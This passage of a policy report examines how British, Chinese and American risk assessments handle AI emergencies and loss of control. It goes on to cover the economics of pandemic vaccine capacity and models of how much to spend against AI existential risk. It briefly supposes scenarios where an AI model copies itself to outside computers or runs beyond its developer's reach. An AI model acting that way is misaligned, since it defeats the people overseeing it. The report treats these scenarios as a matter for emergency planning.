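For chronic risks, organisations have to write the scenarios themselves. The analysis explains how to run a workshop in which a group picks several chronic risks, perhaps at random, and imagines how they might combine. The group then follows one scenario up to 20 years ahead and chooses the three most important responses. In the example provided, criminals use AI to design ransomware, and firms cannot hire enough security staff to keep up. The analysis tells facilitators not to reject any idea as too improbable, but to steer the discussion away from utopian and dystopian extremes. The workshop may help a business plan for staff shortages, but it does not oblige any department to prepare for an AI emergency.

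Chronic risks affect the register indirectly. At every update, the departments responsible for acute risks must show how chronic risks, including AI, worsen the emergencies they cover. The department that writes the cyber attack scenario, for instance, has to consider how AI helps attackers. AI can therefore raise the score of an existing entry, but this process does not cover emergencies that have no entry.

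### AI in the British register since 2023

The UK's 2023 national risk register listed 89 risks, up from 38 in 2020. In its foreword, the deputy prime minister, Oliver Dowden, wrote that AI was transforming the world and brought opportunities as well as risks. By then, officials had moved chronic risks out of the register to assess them separately.

In its *Response to the National Risk Register 2023*, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR), a British think tank, welcomed the new edition's openness but objected that it included no acute AI risks, even though the government had accepted that AI risks were both chronic and acute. CLTR's examples of sudden harm that AI could worsen included accidents, cyber attacks and disinformation. It also wanted the register to show which department was responsible for each risk, and the separate assessment of chronic risks to cover extreme outcomes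 over 15 to 25 years.

The next edition, the UK government's *National Risk Register 2025*, came out that January, again with 89 risks and with a short section on chronic ones. The *Chronic Risks Analysis* followed six months later. Its AI entry focuses on the most advanced general-purpose models and lists harms including biased decisions, fraud, child abuse images, job losses and a shrinking tax base. It also links AI to two acute risks, cyber attacks and attacks with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, the latter because models might help someone design a bioweapon. The longer-term uncertainties it lists include an AI arms race between countries, which could make it harder to agree on limits to misuse.

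Officials did not mention loss of control over AI systems, and came closest when they remarked that AI might advance faster than safety measures. They also expected businesses to use advanced AI more to combine people with machines than to automate jobs fully. They may be right, but many of the forecasters described earlier think full automation of much office work is possible within a couple of decades, and the entry includes no scenario for it.

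In February 2026 an MP asked whether the next register would include loss-of-control scenarios. Dan Jarvis, then a Cabinet Office minister, said in his written reply, *Artificial Intelligence* (Jarvis, 2026), that the government keeps every risk under review and that the 2025 register refers to AI as a chronic risk. He did not say whether the next register would include the scenarios, but said that the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology has its own AI risk register, which includes them.

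So some officials have written such scenarios. But the government describes the classified National Security Risk Assessment as its "single, authoritative articulation" of the most serious acute risks. Jarvis did not say whether the science department's scenarios lead to any planning elsewhere.

That month, an MP also asked what mechanisms coordinate preparation for loss of control across government. In a reply under the same title (Narayan, 2026), the junior science minister Kanishka Narayan wrote that many experts take the possibility seriously. He cited research at the AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models, and the Alignment Project, a fund of up to £27 million for research into making AI systems do what people intend. He did not name a coordinating mechanism, though one may exist, and the research he cited is about preventing loss of control rather than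 responding to it.

On the same day, in reply to a broader question, Narayan wrote that the government was preparing for AI risks including "very rapid progress with transformative impacts on society and national security". This is hard to reconcile with a category defined by gradual harm, because at least some consequences of very rapid change would be acute by the government's own definition.

The July 2026 register has six more risks than the 2025 edition, but the government still lists AI as a chronic risk. Under the heading "technology and AI", officials explain that people now depend on vulnerable systems and that AI can make cyber attacks faster and easier to launch. For this reason, they added one entry for a failure of digital services, like the worldwide IT outage of July 2024, and two for data infrastructure. None of the new entries the government announced covers an emergency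 caused by an AI system's own behaviour.

Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK's National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings* describes some of these scenarios. In one, attackers break into a data centre and steal its customers' information, and full recovery takes years. In another, they put destructive software into a water company's control systems, and supplies take several months to recover. Officials rated the impact of both as moderate, with up to 200 deaths and costs in the hundreds of millions of pounds. AI appears in these scenarios, if at all, as a human attacker's tool.

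### Do the entry rules keep AI out?

A risk can enter the register only if it could have a substantial impact on safety, security or critical systems at national level. A serious AI emergency would easily meet that requirement. The rules on time and likelihood look like a bigger obstacle, and the older version of them is easy to confuse with the current one.

The minimum likelihood of 1 in 100,000 that Hallett describes comes from the 2019 method, when officials looked two years ahead. For the 2023 register, they extended this period to five years for all risks except malicious acts. The government's 2026 guide gives no minimum likelihood.

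An AI emergency could fall under either period. If a company's model copied itself to outside computers without anyone intending it, officials would presumably call that an accident and use five years. If a criminal group stole the model and released it, they would use two. Suppose the annual probability were 2% in both cases, close to the rate that LEAP's experts imply for the arrival of AGI. The chance over each period would be

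$$1 - 0.98^5 \approx 9.6\% \qquad \text{and} \qquad 1 - 0.98^2 \approx 4.0\%$$

The accident would score 4 for likelihood, the same as a pandemic, and the malicious act would score 3. Most arrivals of AGI might cause no emergency. If only one in ten caused one, the chance of an emergency would be about 1% over five years and 0.4% over two, both of which score 2. All of these probabilities are at least hundreds of times higher than 1 in 100,000.

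AI would therefore meet the likelihood rules on any of these estimates. Officials leave it out because they have classed it as a chronic risk, and because an acute entry needs a specific event that they can describe and quantify.

The five-year period works poorly for growing risks. An emergency that is very unlikely before 2031 but quite likely by 2035 gets a low score today, and the score rises only when little time remains to prepare. The *Chronic Risks Analysis* workshop covers risks up to 20 years ahead, but it assigns no probabilities, and no department has to act on its results.

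### China's emergency plan

China has gone further than Britain in treating AI as a possible emergency. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) traces how this happened. The State Council's National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 lists "artificial intelligence security" among areas for monitoring and prevention, alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. In April 2025, Xi Jinping told a study session of the Politburo, the Communist Party's leadership body, that China should set up technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response for AI.

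In September 2025 TC260, the committee that writes China's cybersecurity standards, published more detailed guidance. It sets out how companies that provide generative AI services should handle an emergency in four phases, taken from the country's general emergency law: prevention and preparation, monitoring and warning, response and rescue, and recovery. The guidance sorts incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity. TC260 also updated its non-binding AI safety framework that month and added preventing loss of control to the framework's principles.

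Officials can use severity levels to grade an incident when it happens, according to the harm it does. This avoids having to estimate its likelihood beforehand, which is a problem for British risk assessors. But planners get no scenario in advance, and therefore no estimate of how many staff or how much equipment they might need.

Zhang and colleagues conclude from the 2025 plan that the Chinese authorities are seriously considering catastrophic AI risks, but this relies heavily on one item in a list. The ten incident categories come from an existing standard for security incidents. Zhang and colleagues themselves find that current Chinese rules mostly address harmful content and ordinary security failures, and they describe the mechanisms for reducing catastrophic risk before an emergency as underdeveloped. China has made AI an official type of emergency, but so far its detailed instructions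 are for companies dealing with fairly familiar incidents.

### The American assessment

The Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act, which became US law in December 2022, requires officials to study catastrophic risks as a group. It defines global catastrophic risk as the risk of events that could significantly harm or set back human civilisation worldwide. Its examples include severe pandemics, nuclear war and "intentional or accidental threats" from emerging technologies. The Secretary of Homeland Security and the head of the Federal Emergency Management Agency had to report to Congress within a year and must report again every ten years. The second report is therefore due in December 2033, about when Metaculus users expect AGI to arrive.

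*Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024), which RAND produced at the request of the Department of Homeland Security, covers AI, asteroids and comets, nuclear war, climate change, pandemics and supervolcanoes. The researchers used the geological record to estimate the annual probability of the largest supervolcanic eruptions at about 1 in 15,000. They gave no number for an AI catastrophe and called its likelihood "deeply uncertain", because it depends partly on human decisions and they found little evidence or rigorous modelling to work from.

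They still wrote that AI could increase the risks from nuclear war, pandemics and climate change, destabilise governments, economies and infrastructure, and leave people unable to direct their own affairs. They listed preventive measures such as human oversight of high-risk decisions, monitoring of systems in use and a pause in development until safety protocols exist. But they marked AI "not applicable" in the part of the table for emergency response and recovery, because the possible pathways and outcomes were too uncertain.

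This gap is surprising because the same table lists measures for other dangers. For supervolcanoes, Willis and colleagues mention evacuations and speculative schemes to hold back erupted material with tents in the stratosphere. They also found little evidence about pandemics from engineered pathogens, but they recommended faster development of drugs and vaccines, which would help whatever the pathogen's origin. Some AI measures are similarly general. The researchers suggest keeping the ability to modify or withdraw an AI system after harm occurs, which is a form of response. Uncertainty makes it hard to write a detailed plan, but officials could still list the powers and contacts they would need.

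Willis and colleagues advised governments to develop plans once a risk assessment has adequate evidence, and to fund research where the evidence is thin. Following only that advice would delay planning for AI until evidence arrived, and the clearest evidence might be a disaster. They also recommended adapting planning methods to uncertainties that research cannot resolve, and this advice suits AI better.

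### Should AI have its own entry?

An acute entry would give one department a duty to plan and give other departments, local planners and businesses a common scenario to prepare for. Britain could add one while still classing AI in general as a chronic risk. Climate change is also a chronic risk, but the register has separate entries for heatwaves and three kinds of flood, because climate change makes those sudden events more likely. In the same way, officials could leave AI's effects on jobs and tax revenue in the *Chronic Risks Analysis*, since they can't be dealt with quickly, and write an acute entry for a loss-of-control incident.

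Officials can fairly object that they have no basis for scoring the likelihood of AI risks. Researchers in Australia, which has no national risk assessment of its own, tried to produce such scores using the British method. *AI's national-security risks are falling through the gaps* (The Strategist, 2025), an article on the Australian Strategic Policy Institute's website, reports that 64 experts in AI and governance assessed five threats. They put the probability of loss of control within five years at 10–20%, which gives it a likelihood score of 4 on the British scale, the same as a pandemic.

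The AI score is less reliable than the pandemic score because it comes entirely from expert opinion, and people who agree to assess AI threats may be more worried than most of their colleagues. But a score of 4 covers a range from 5% to 25%, so the experts could be wrong by a factor of two and the score would still be 4 or very close to it.

The register already includes other risks without a likelihood score. CLTR noted that the public 2023 edition gave no scores for an attack on a NATO member or on Britain itself. Estimates of the chance of nuclear war this century range from negligible to more than 80%, according to Willis and colleagues, but governments still plan for it. Officials could likewise publish an AI scenario with an impact score and no likelihood. They could not then rank it against floods or power cuts, so the entry would help the Treasury less in deciding how much to spend.

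The danger of fixing on one scenario, as Britain did with influenza, is harder to answer. An AI scenario would rest on weaker evidence than the influenza one did, and it could be out of date within months. A plan built around one company's model running in one data centre would be of little use once many organisations had similar models. Writing no scenario would avoid this mistake but leave planners no readier for emergencies they have not imagined. Two contrasting scenarios would be better, for example one in which the developer can still shut the system down and one in which copies are already running on computers abroad. The two would require different responses from government, as a coronavirus and influenza did.

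The other main argument against a separate entry is that existing entries already cover the consequences. If AI helps someone cut off a city's water, engineers and tanker drivers will do the same work as after any other attack. The government seems to take this approach. When an MP asked in May 2026 whether it had assessed AI-enabled attacks on critical infrastructure, Jarvis described its work with infrastructure owners on cyber threats in general.

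Existing plans work well for repairing the damage from an AI incident, but less well for stopping its cause. To end a loss-of-control incident, officials might need to find out where a model is running, get its developer's engineers to explain it, and persuade or order cloud companies at home and abroad to cut it off. A plan for a water shortage includes none of these steps. The existing entries also treat each attack as a separate event, but an AI system able to break into one water company could probably attack several at once, along with the firms that would help them recover.

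The government may soon have a better method for writing such an entry, because it plans to introduce changes from 2027 after reviewing how it assesses risks.

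## What is it worth to build vaccine capacity before a pandemic starts?

Officials can use a risk register to decide what to plan for, but not how much to spend. Economists have studied the spending question in most detail for vaccine factories, because COVID-19 showed both what a month of delay costs and what manufacturers charge. After the disease appeared, manufacturers took about two years to make enough vaccine for 70% of the world's people. Glennerster, Snyder and Tan (2023), in *Calculating the Costs and Benefits of Advance Preparations for Future Pandemics*, attribute most of that time to expanding production after regulators approved the first vaccines. They argue that governments should pay for much of the capacity before the next pandemic.

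### Why a fixed price does not buy speed

Castillo, Ahuja and colleagues (2021) estimate in *Market design to accelerate COVID-19 vaccine supply* that the pandemic cost the world $1 trillion a month. They doubled the value of lost output to account for deaths, illness and missed schooling. On that basis, factories able to make 3 billion courses a year (a course is all the doses one person needs) would avoid $17.4 trillion of harm over two years, or about $5,800 for each course of yearly capacity. Governments were paying $6 to $40 a course.

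The $5,800 average overstates what one more factory would add, because the first doses go to the people most at risk. Castillo and colleagues estimated that another billion courses of yearly capacity would be worth $989 a course if ready by April 2021 and $576 if ready by July. Even the lower figure is 14 times the highest price.

A higher price would not close this gap by itself. *Expanding capacity for vaccines against Covid-19 and future pandemics* (Athey, Castillo and colleagues, 2022) describes a firm with a contract to vaccinate a billion people at $40 each. The firm receives $40 billion whether it takes a month or a year, but finishing in a month requires twelve times as much factory capacity, so a profit-seeking firm will build the smaller factory.

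Firms also prefer to wait for clinical trial results before they build, since most vaccines fail. In August 2020, even the most promising COVID-19 candidates had less than a 29% chance of success, according to one estimate that Athey and colleagues use. Economists call building while trials are still running at-risk investment. If at-risk investment brings all the world's vaccine capacity forward by three months, and the pandemic costs $1 trillion a month, the world gains $3 trillion. But the firm gets the same price only slightly sooner, and may lose the whole cost of the factory if the vaccine fails.

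Contract deadlines did not prevent delays in vaccine deliveries. By the agreed date, AstraZeneca had delivered only a third of the 300 million doses it had promised the European Union. The EU asked a court for €10 per dose for each day of delay, but the judge extended the deadlines and limited the penalty to €10 per dose in total. A penalty close to the real cost of the delay would have bankrupted the company before it could pay.

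Athey and colleagues recommend that governments buy factory capacity instead of a set number of doses. A country that orders doses makes other countries wait longer, but if it pays for a new production line, that line can supply other countries once its own people are vaccinated. This works less well when equipment and ingredients are scarce, because governments then compete for those. Suppliers can expand more easily between pandemics, which is a large part of the case for building early.

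### The Glennerster, Snyder and Tan model

Glennerster and colleagues start from the estimates by Marani and colleagues described earlier, which put the annual probability of a pandemic as bad as COVID-19 at about 1%. They estimate what pandemics of each size would cost. They value each death at $1.3 million, a worldwide average based on studies of how people trade money against small risks of dying. For lost output, they fit a line through five epidemics, from Zika to the 1918 influenza, and find that losses roughly triple when the death rate rises tenfold. They also include the future earnings children lose when schools close.

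The expected loss from pandemics comes to $712 billion a year. Deaths account for 73% of it, so the value placed on a life affects the estimate much more than the line fitted to five data points. The estimate also excludes any pandemic deadlier than the highest credible estimate for 1918. Without that limit, the expected loss roughly doubles.

Their programme would add enough factories to make 24 billion vaccine courses a year. The aim is to vaccinate 70% of the world's roughly eight billion people, about 5.5 billion, within six months, which requires a working rate of 11 billion courses a year. The programme would build more than that because nobody can know in advance which type of vaccine will succeed, so much of the capacity would be unusable at first. They assume that, for a type that does succeed, 30% of the capacity could start at once, another 40% could switch over within two to six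 months, and the rest would be useless in that pandemic. They also allow a 20% chance that no vaccine works.

A third of the capacity would be for mRNA vaccines, which carry genetic instructions for making part of the virus, and would cost $1.50 per course of yearly capacity. The rest would be for other types, at $3. In billions of dollars, the up-front cost is therefore

$$8 \times 1.50 + 16 \times 3.00 = 60$$

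Depreciation of 8% a year adds about $5 billion a year for upkeep.

Glennerster and colleagues compare this programme with what governments would probably do otherwise, which is to build capacity at risk, as fast as possible, once a pandemic begins. Supply shortages would then limit new capacity to about 4.5 billion courses a year. The table gives the results up to the end of the next pandemic at least half as deadly as COVID-19, in present values that discount future sums by 4% a year.

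| Billions of dollars | Build in advance | Wait for the pandemic | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm avoided | 785 | 246 | 539 |
| Cost, after renting out spare capacity | 50 | 15 | 35 |
| Net benefit | 735 | 231 | 504 |

Nearly all the gain comes from reaching 70% coverage about seven months sooner. Building early also cuts spending during the pandemic by about $32 billion, because factories cost more when every government wants one at once. A programme half the size would produce a gain of $303 billion, and one nearly twice the size, costing $113 billion up front, would produce $705 billion. The first $30 billion therefore produces a larger gain than the second $30 billion.

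The authors changed their assumptions one at a time to see how far the gain would fall or rise.

| Change in assumption | Gain over waiting |
|---|---|
| None | $504 billion |
| Pandemics half as frequent | $293 billion |
| Pandemics twice as frequent | $749 billion |
| Vaccines can avert 30% of the remaining harm, not 50% | $288 billion |
| Discount rate of 6% | $328 billion |
| Discount rate of 2% | $1,045 billion |
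| No limit on how deadly a pandemic can be | $1,255 billion |

Waiting would be the better choice only if pandemics were at least 20 times rarer than assumed. But several assumptions could be wrong at once. The gain would fall to roughly $100 billion if pandemics were half as frequent, vaccines could avert only 30% of the harm, and the discount rate were 6%, with the benefits reduced in proportion for all three. That is a fifth of the headline figure but still well above the cost.

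### Who would pay

The headline gain assumes that every country joins the programme. A country that builds early also helps countries that don't, because it competes less for factory capacity once the pandemic starts and can later export what it makes. So each government would rather have the others build first, which economists call free-riding.

Without an agreement, some countries would probably still build capacity, but the world would have too little. If every other country holds back, competition for vaccines in the next pandemic will be fierce, and a country with its own factories will benefit most. Glennerster and colleagues estimate that the United States would gain $61 billion, or $183 per person, from a programme of its own on the same scale relative to its population, and that Brazil would gain $15 billion, or $70 per person.

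An agreement would have to settle who pays. If countries contributed according to GDP and received vaccines according to population, rich countries would subsidise poor ones heavily and might refuse to join. A rich country may be more likely to join if it believes the deal will collapse without it, since there would then be no deal to free-ride on.

### A break-even rule

The paper's model has many parameters, but a simpler calculation shows how the main ones interact. Suppose a government builds capacity for a single future event with a constant annual probability *p*. It pays *K* up front and *m* each year until the event, when it uses up the capacity and avoids a loss of *B*. The discount rate is *r*.

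Nobody knows when the event will come, so the benefit has to be averaged over all the years in which it might. A payment of one dollar that arrives with the event is worth, on average today,

$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\frac{p(1-p)^t}{(1+r)^{t+1}}=\frac{p}{r+p}$$

The yearly payments until the event are worth *m*/(*r* + *p*) by the same method. Building early pays if the expected benefit exceeds the expected cost:

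$$\frac{pB}{r+p} > K+\frac{m}{r+p}$$

Multiplying both sides by *r* + *p* and collecting the terms in *p* gives

$$p > \frac{m+rK}{B-K}$$

The numerator is the yearly cost of holding the capacity, which is the upkeep plus the return the government could have earned on *K* elsewhere. With the programme's costs and a 4% discount rate, that is $5 billion + 0.04 × $60 billion = $7.4 billion a year. If the annual probability is 1%, *B* − *K* must be at least $740 billion, so the capacity must prevent about $800 billion in losses.

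| Loss avoided (*B*) | Break-even annual probability | One event in about |
|---|---|---|
| $400 billion | 2.2% | 46 years |
| $800 billion | 1.0% | 100 years |
| $1.3 trillion | 0.6% | 170 years |
| $3 trillion | 0.25% | 400 years |

Castillo and colleagues assumed a capacity of 3 billion courses of COVID-19 vaccine a year, with half of it ready in January 2021 and the other half in April. They estimated that having all of it in January would have been worth another $1.3 trillion, well above the $800 billion threshold. However, that estimate is for vaccines already known to work. With Glennerster and colleagues' deductions for a 20% chance of failure and for only half the harm being avoidable, it falls to about $520 billion, which is below the threshold. Athey and colleagues calculate that bringing all the capacity forward by three months would be worth $3 trillion, or $1.2 trillion after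 the same deductions. The advance programme would speed up vaccination by about seven months, so it probably meets the threshold, but a programme that saved much less time might not.

The rule leaves out several parts of the paper's model. It compares building early with doing nothing, but governments would certainly build something during a pandemic, so *B* should count only the extra loss avoided. It also assumes that every pandemic is the same size and that losses don't grow as the world gets richer. Finally, it omits rent. Glennerster and colleagues assume that manufacturers would use the spare capacity for ordinary vaccines between pandemics and that this would recover 70% of its cost. If so, *K* and *m* both fall by 70%, and the loss the capacity must avoid falls from $800 billion to $240 billion.

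The rule also treats the decision as now or never, although a government can often build later. The rule needs a value for *p*, which Marani's record provides for pandemics.

### Paying before the results: Operation Warp Speed

Governments can pay for vaccines through push funding, which covers a firm's costs whether or not its vaccine works, or pull funding, which pays only for success. An advance market commitment is a form of pull funding in which buyers promise to pay a set price for a vaccine that does not yet exist if it meets their specification. Gavi, an international vaccine alliance, piloted one for pneumococcal vaccine, which protects against a common cause of pneumonia. Glennerster, Che and colleagues explain in *Investing in Vaccines to Mitigate Harm from COVID-19 and Future Pandemics* that the developer bears the risk of failure and the funder bears the risk that the vaccine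 is worth less by the time it arrives. An advance market commitment suits a funder who knows what product is needed but not which firm can make it.

An advance market commitment works less well for at-risk factories, because a single price high enough to attract firms with poor odds would overpay those with good ones. Athey and colleagues propose a mixture. The government pays 85% of the cost of a factory during the trials and promises a bonus for early doses if the vaccine succeeds. Suppose a firm must build enough capacity to supply 250 million courses in three months, which costs $10 billion, of which the firm pays $1.5 billion. If its chance of success is 18.4%, it breaks even at a bonus of

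$$\frac{1{,}500}{0.184 \times 250} \approx 33$$

dollars a course. Halving the chance of success doubles the bonus. The firm's 15% share is there to discourage firms that have no realistic chance.

Operation Warp Speed, which the US government announced in May 2020, tested paying for vaccines that might fail, though during a pandemic and not before one. The defence and health departments funded six vaccines of three types in parallel, so that a flaw in one type would not stop them all. Each company's first production contract was for 100 million doses, according to the Government Accountability Office's *COVID-19* (2021).

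| Company | First production contract | Payment before authorisation | Progress by late March 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pfizer | $1.95 billion | No | Authorised, December 2020 |
| Moderna | $1.2 billion | Yes | Authorised, December 2020 |
| Janssen | $1 billion | Yes | Authorised, February 2021 |
| AstraZeneca | $1.2 billion | Yes | In final-stage trials |
| Novavax | $1.6 billion | Yes | In final-stage trials |
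| Sanofi | $1.8 billion | Yes | Final-stage trials not yet begun |

Including money for development, the first 600 million doses cost about $12.8 billion. Five of the six companies received payments as they reached agreed milestones, before regulators had decided on their vaccines. Moderna also earned an extra $3 a dose for getting authorisation by the end of January 2021. The government could cancel the contracts if a vaccine failed and, in most cases, pay only for the work already done. About $4.6 billion of the first production contracts went to the three vaccines that regulators had not authorised by late March. The government funded these vaccines too because it didn't know which would succeed, and not all of that money was wasted, since a late vaccine can still be useful.

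Quality failures wasted far more doses. Emergent BioSolutions, a contract manufacturer that the government had paid to keep capacity in reserve, made the active ingredient for Janssen and AstraZeneca at its Baltimore plant. Cross-contamination of doses there came to light in March 2021. By August 2022, the House Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis (2022) put Emergent's total waste at 525 million doses, not far short of the 600 million in the first contracts.

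GAO's *Operation Warp Speed* (2021) found that manufacturers had released 63.7 million doses by the end of January 2021, against a programme goal of 300 million. One factory waited four to twelve weeks for materials that used to arrive within a week, and programme officials asked for 16 defence department staff to help with quality control at two sites. The government could not end these shortages quickly with money, which supports the argument for building capacity and stockpiling materials before a pandemic.

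The vaccines brought very large benefits, though estimates vary. A study described by SciTechDaily found that early vaccination prevented nearly 140,000 deaths in the United States by the second week of May 2021. Glennerster, Che and colleagues cite an estimate that vaccines prevented over 14 million deaths worldwide in the first year. A later study by Ioannidis and colleagues found only 2.5 million from December 2020 to October 2024, according to ASCP's *Study Suggests COVID-19 Vaccinations Saved Millions* (2025). RealClearHealth's *The Truth About Operation Warp Speed* (2025), an opinion article by the researcher who made the estimate, reports that vaccines and treatments brought the US economy about $930 billion in extra activity in their first year, plus $371 billion from fewer deaths. Not all of these benefits came from paying at risk, because Pfizer, whose vaccine was the first to be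 authorised, received nothing from its contract until authorisation.

Athey and colleagues think Operation Warp Speed was too small. It spent $18 billion on six vaccine candidates, while a model they cite supported spending more than three times as much on 27. In that model, five well-chosen candidates have a 71% chance of producing at least one success, and fifteen have an 86% chance. The ten extra candidates add an average of only 1.5 percentage points each, but even one point is worth billions of dollars when a working vaccine avoids trillions of dollars of harm.

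### Objections to building early

Factories are of little use if people refuse the vaccine. Glennerster, Snyder and Tan allow for this by assuming that vaccines can avert only half of the remaining harm, and that share would have to fall to about 3% before waiting to build capacity became the better choice. Glennerster, Che and colleagues write that in most countries short supply held back COVID-19 vaccination more than refusal did, and that people in poorer countries were less hesitant than those in rich ones. Refusal could be more common in the next pandemic. The harm it caused would depend on who refused, because by one estimate that Athey and colleagues cite, vaccinating the first 20% of the population achieves 80% of the possible reduction in COVID-19 deaths.

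Idle factories are a more practical problem. *Outlook of pandemic preparedness in a post-COVID-19 world*, a review article, warns that new plants are at risk when demand for their vaccines is limited, and a plant without regular work loses trained staff. The Associated Press (2022) reported that congressional investigators blamed inexperienced staff and high turnover for part of the contamination at Emergent. Glennerster, Che and colleagues therefore propose having reserve plants make routine vaccines in rotation, or paying manufacturers to store equipment and add production lines when needed. Germany signed contracts of this kind with five manufacturers in 2022. But routine demand may not fill 24 billion courses of extra capacity. If manufacturers could not rent out any of it, the loss the capacity must avoid would go back up from $240 billion to $800 billion.

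Others would rather spend the money on surveillance, or on stopping viruses from passing from animals to people. Preventing a pandemic avoids all of its harm, whereas a vaccine arrives after some of the damage is done. Glennerster, Snyder and Tan believe that vaccine production is among the most cost-effective preparations, but their model compares it only with waiting, so we can't conclude from it that prevention would return less. Even if prevention halved the frequency of pandemics, the vaccine programme would still gain $293 billion, so there is a case for paying for both.

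## How much should a government spend when it cannot date the event?

Glennerster, Snyder and Tan could put a price on vaccine factories because they had four centuries of data on how often epidemics occur. Nobody has a comparable rate for transformative AI, and the harm it might do is as uncertain as its date. Some economists have still tried to set a budget by asking what people would pay to avoid a small chance of dying.

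### A budget derived from COVID-19

The Stanford economist Charles Jones notes in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025) that the United States gave up nearly 4% of GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic, through lockdowns and people's own caution, in response to a disease with a mortality rate of about 0.3%. Many AI experts think the chance that AI kills everyone is higher than that. In the survey he cites, of more than 2,500 published AI researchers, the median answer was 5% or 10%, depending on the wording. He argues that spending on a similar scale to reduce the danger could therefore be worthwhile.

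He reaches a similar figure from the value of a statistical life, which officials use to decide whether a safety rule is worth its cost. American agencies use about $10 million, so avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than GDP per person (about $85,000). If the danger could arrive at any point over the next two decades, people could spread that sum over 20 years and each pay $5,000 a year, or more than 5% of GDP.

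This would be the right budget only if the money removed the whole risk, so Jones built a model in which it removes part of it. People live through one period, ten years in the baseline. They divide their income between consumption and spending on safety, and at the end of the period they face a single risk of extinction. If they survive, they enjoy the rest of their lives. The risk they face after spending *x* is

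$$\delta(x)=\delta_0\left[(1-\phi)+\phi e^{-\alpha x}\right]$$

Here $\delta_0$ is the risk with no spending, $\phi$ is the share of that risk that spending can remove, and $\alpha$ sets how quickly that share shrinks as spending rises. Each extra dollar achieves less than the one before. People should keep spending until another dollar reduces the risk by an amount they value at one dollar.

In Jones's baseline, the risk is 1%, spending can remove at most half of it, and spending a full year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. It is then best to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which leaves a risk of 0.67%. Jones also changed the assumptions one at a time.

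| Change from the baseline | Best yearly spending (share of GDP) |
|---|---|
| None | 15.8% |
| Risk of 0.5% without spending, not 1% | 8.3% |
| Risk of 2% without spending | 23.2% |
| Money can remove 20% of the risk, not 50% | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP removes 20% of the removable risk, not 50% | 7.2% |
| A year's GDP removes 80% of the removable risk | 12.5% |
| A life is worth $5 million, not $10 million | 8.3% |
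| The danger comes after 20 years, not 10 | 10.2% |
| People also value one future generation | 29.5% |

People should spend less on safety than in the baseline when the spending works badly, because it is a poor use of money. They should also spend less when it works very well, because a smaller sum achieves most of the benefit.

### When the best budget is nothing

Jones then ran the model 10 million times with randomly drawn assumptions, varying, for example, the risk from 0% to 2% and the share of it that spending could remove from none to all. The best budget averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in about two-thirds of the runs and zero in most of the others.

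Spending nothing is best when even the first dollar buys less than a dollar's worth of safety. Jones gives a rough test for this. In the baseline, removing all of the removable risk would be worth about 60% of a year's GDP. A government that spent its whole GDP on safety for ten years would, very roughly, remove that risk five times over. Multiplying 0.6 by 5 gives 3, and some spending is worthwhile whenever the result is above 1. If spending were a fifth as effective, the result would be 0.6 and the best budget would be zero. The best budget would also be zero if the risk were 0.1%.

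At a risk of 0.3%, the same as COVID-19's mortality rate, his full equation gives a best budget of about 2.7% of GDP, somewhat less than the 4% that Americans gave up. Below a risk of roughly 0.24%, the best budget drops abruptly to zero.

The least certain input is effectiveness. Nobody has measured how much of the danger a given amount of safety research removes, and Jones chose the range for his simulations without data. Each run also assumes that the government knows which case it is in, but a real government must choose one budget without knowing. The 8.1% is therefore an average of the best budgets for many different cases, and the best single budget could be higher or lower. Gilson (2026) quotes Jones in an interview as unsure of the exact figure but sure that it is "way bigger than anything we're spending now". He suggested at least 1% of American GDP, or more than $310 billion a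 year.

### Is the comparison with COVID-19 fair?

The 4% was an unbudgeted loss of output during a crisis, and it funded no factories, staff or plans. Jones accepts that the pandemic was short and that there is little reason to think 4% was the right amount. In earlier work with Robert Hall and Peter Klenow, he estimated that Americans would have been willing to give up 28% of a year's GDP to avoid COVID-19 deaths, assuming a mortality rate of 0.44%.

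People gave up that output to slow the danger itself. The closest AI counterpart would be a deliberate slowdown in AI development, which would mean losing whatever the technology would have produced in the meantime. In *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"*, Danial Lashkari, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, observes that most proposals for reducing AI risk would also affect how fast AI develops, so it is hard to separate a safety budget from a decision about the technology. He adds that the costs of fighting COVID-19 were well defined, while it is less clear what an investment against AI risk would consist of.

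Chevalier (2025), in *Existential AI risk*, raises the problem that if AI could cause extinction, a country that paid to prevent it would protect everyone else just as much. In the pandemic, people who stayed at home in 2020 reduced their own risk most, and a government that paid for vaccines could give them to its own citizens first. Chevalier also questions whether people value preventing extinction at the sum of the individual lives saved, as Jones has to assume.

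She tested this on asteroids, which could also kill people everywhere. By her rough estimate, the annual probability of an asteroid strike fatal to all or a large part of the United States was about 1 in 400,000 before governments acted. She guesses that American efforts since 2015, including a 2022 test that pushed an asteroid off its path, have halved that. Over ten years, that reduction saves about 4,100 American lives on average, at a total cost she generously puts at $3 billion. The government paid about $750,000 per life saved, a tenth of the $7.5 million at which Jones values a life saved ten years from now.

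This is evidence of what governments are willing to pay, while Jones asks what they should pay. In the survey Chevalier cites, 60% of Americans wanted asteroid monitoring to be a top NASA priority, so public indifference does not explain the low spending. She thinks the public may struggle to judge small probabilities, and that countries leave the expense to one another. Both problems look worse for AI, because its probability is contested and a country that held back could lose business to one that didn't. Governments spend more on some slow dangers. Lashkari puts American spending on climate change at 0.6–1.2% of GDP, though the course of climate change is easier to predict and the damage is already visible.

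### The value of waiting

In Jones's model, people choose a budget once and learn nothing afterwards. A real government can spend a little now, watch what happens and decide again next year. Economists call the value of being able to act later "option value". A government facing an uncertain danger can gain it in two conflicting ways. It can prepare, so that it is able to respond when the danger arrives, or it can wait, which avoids irreversible spending on the wrong thing.

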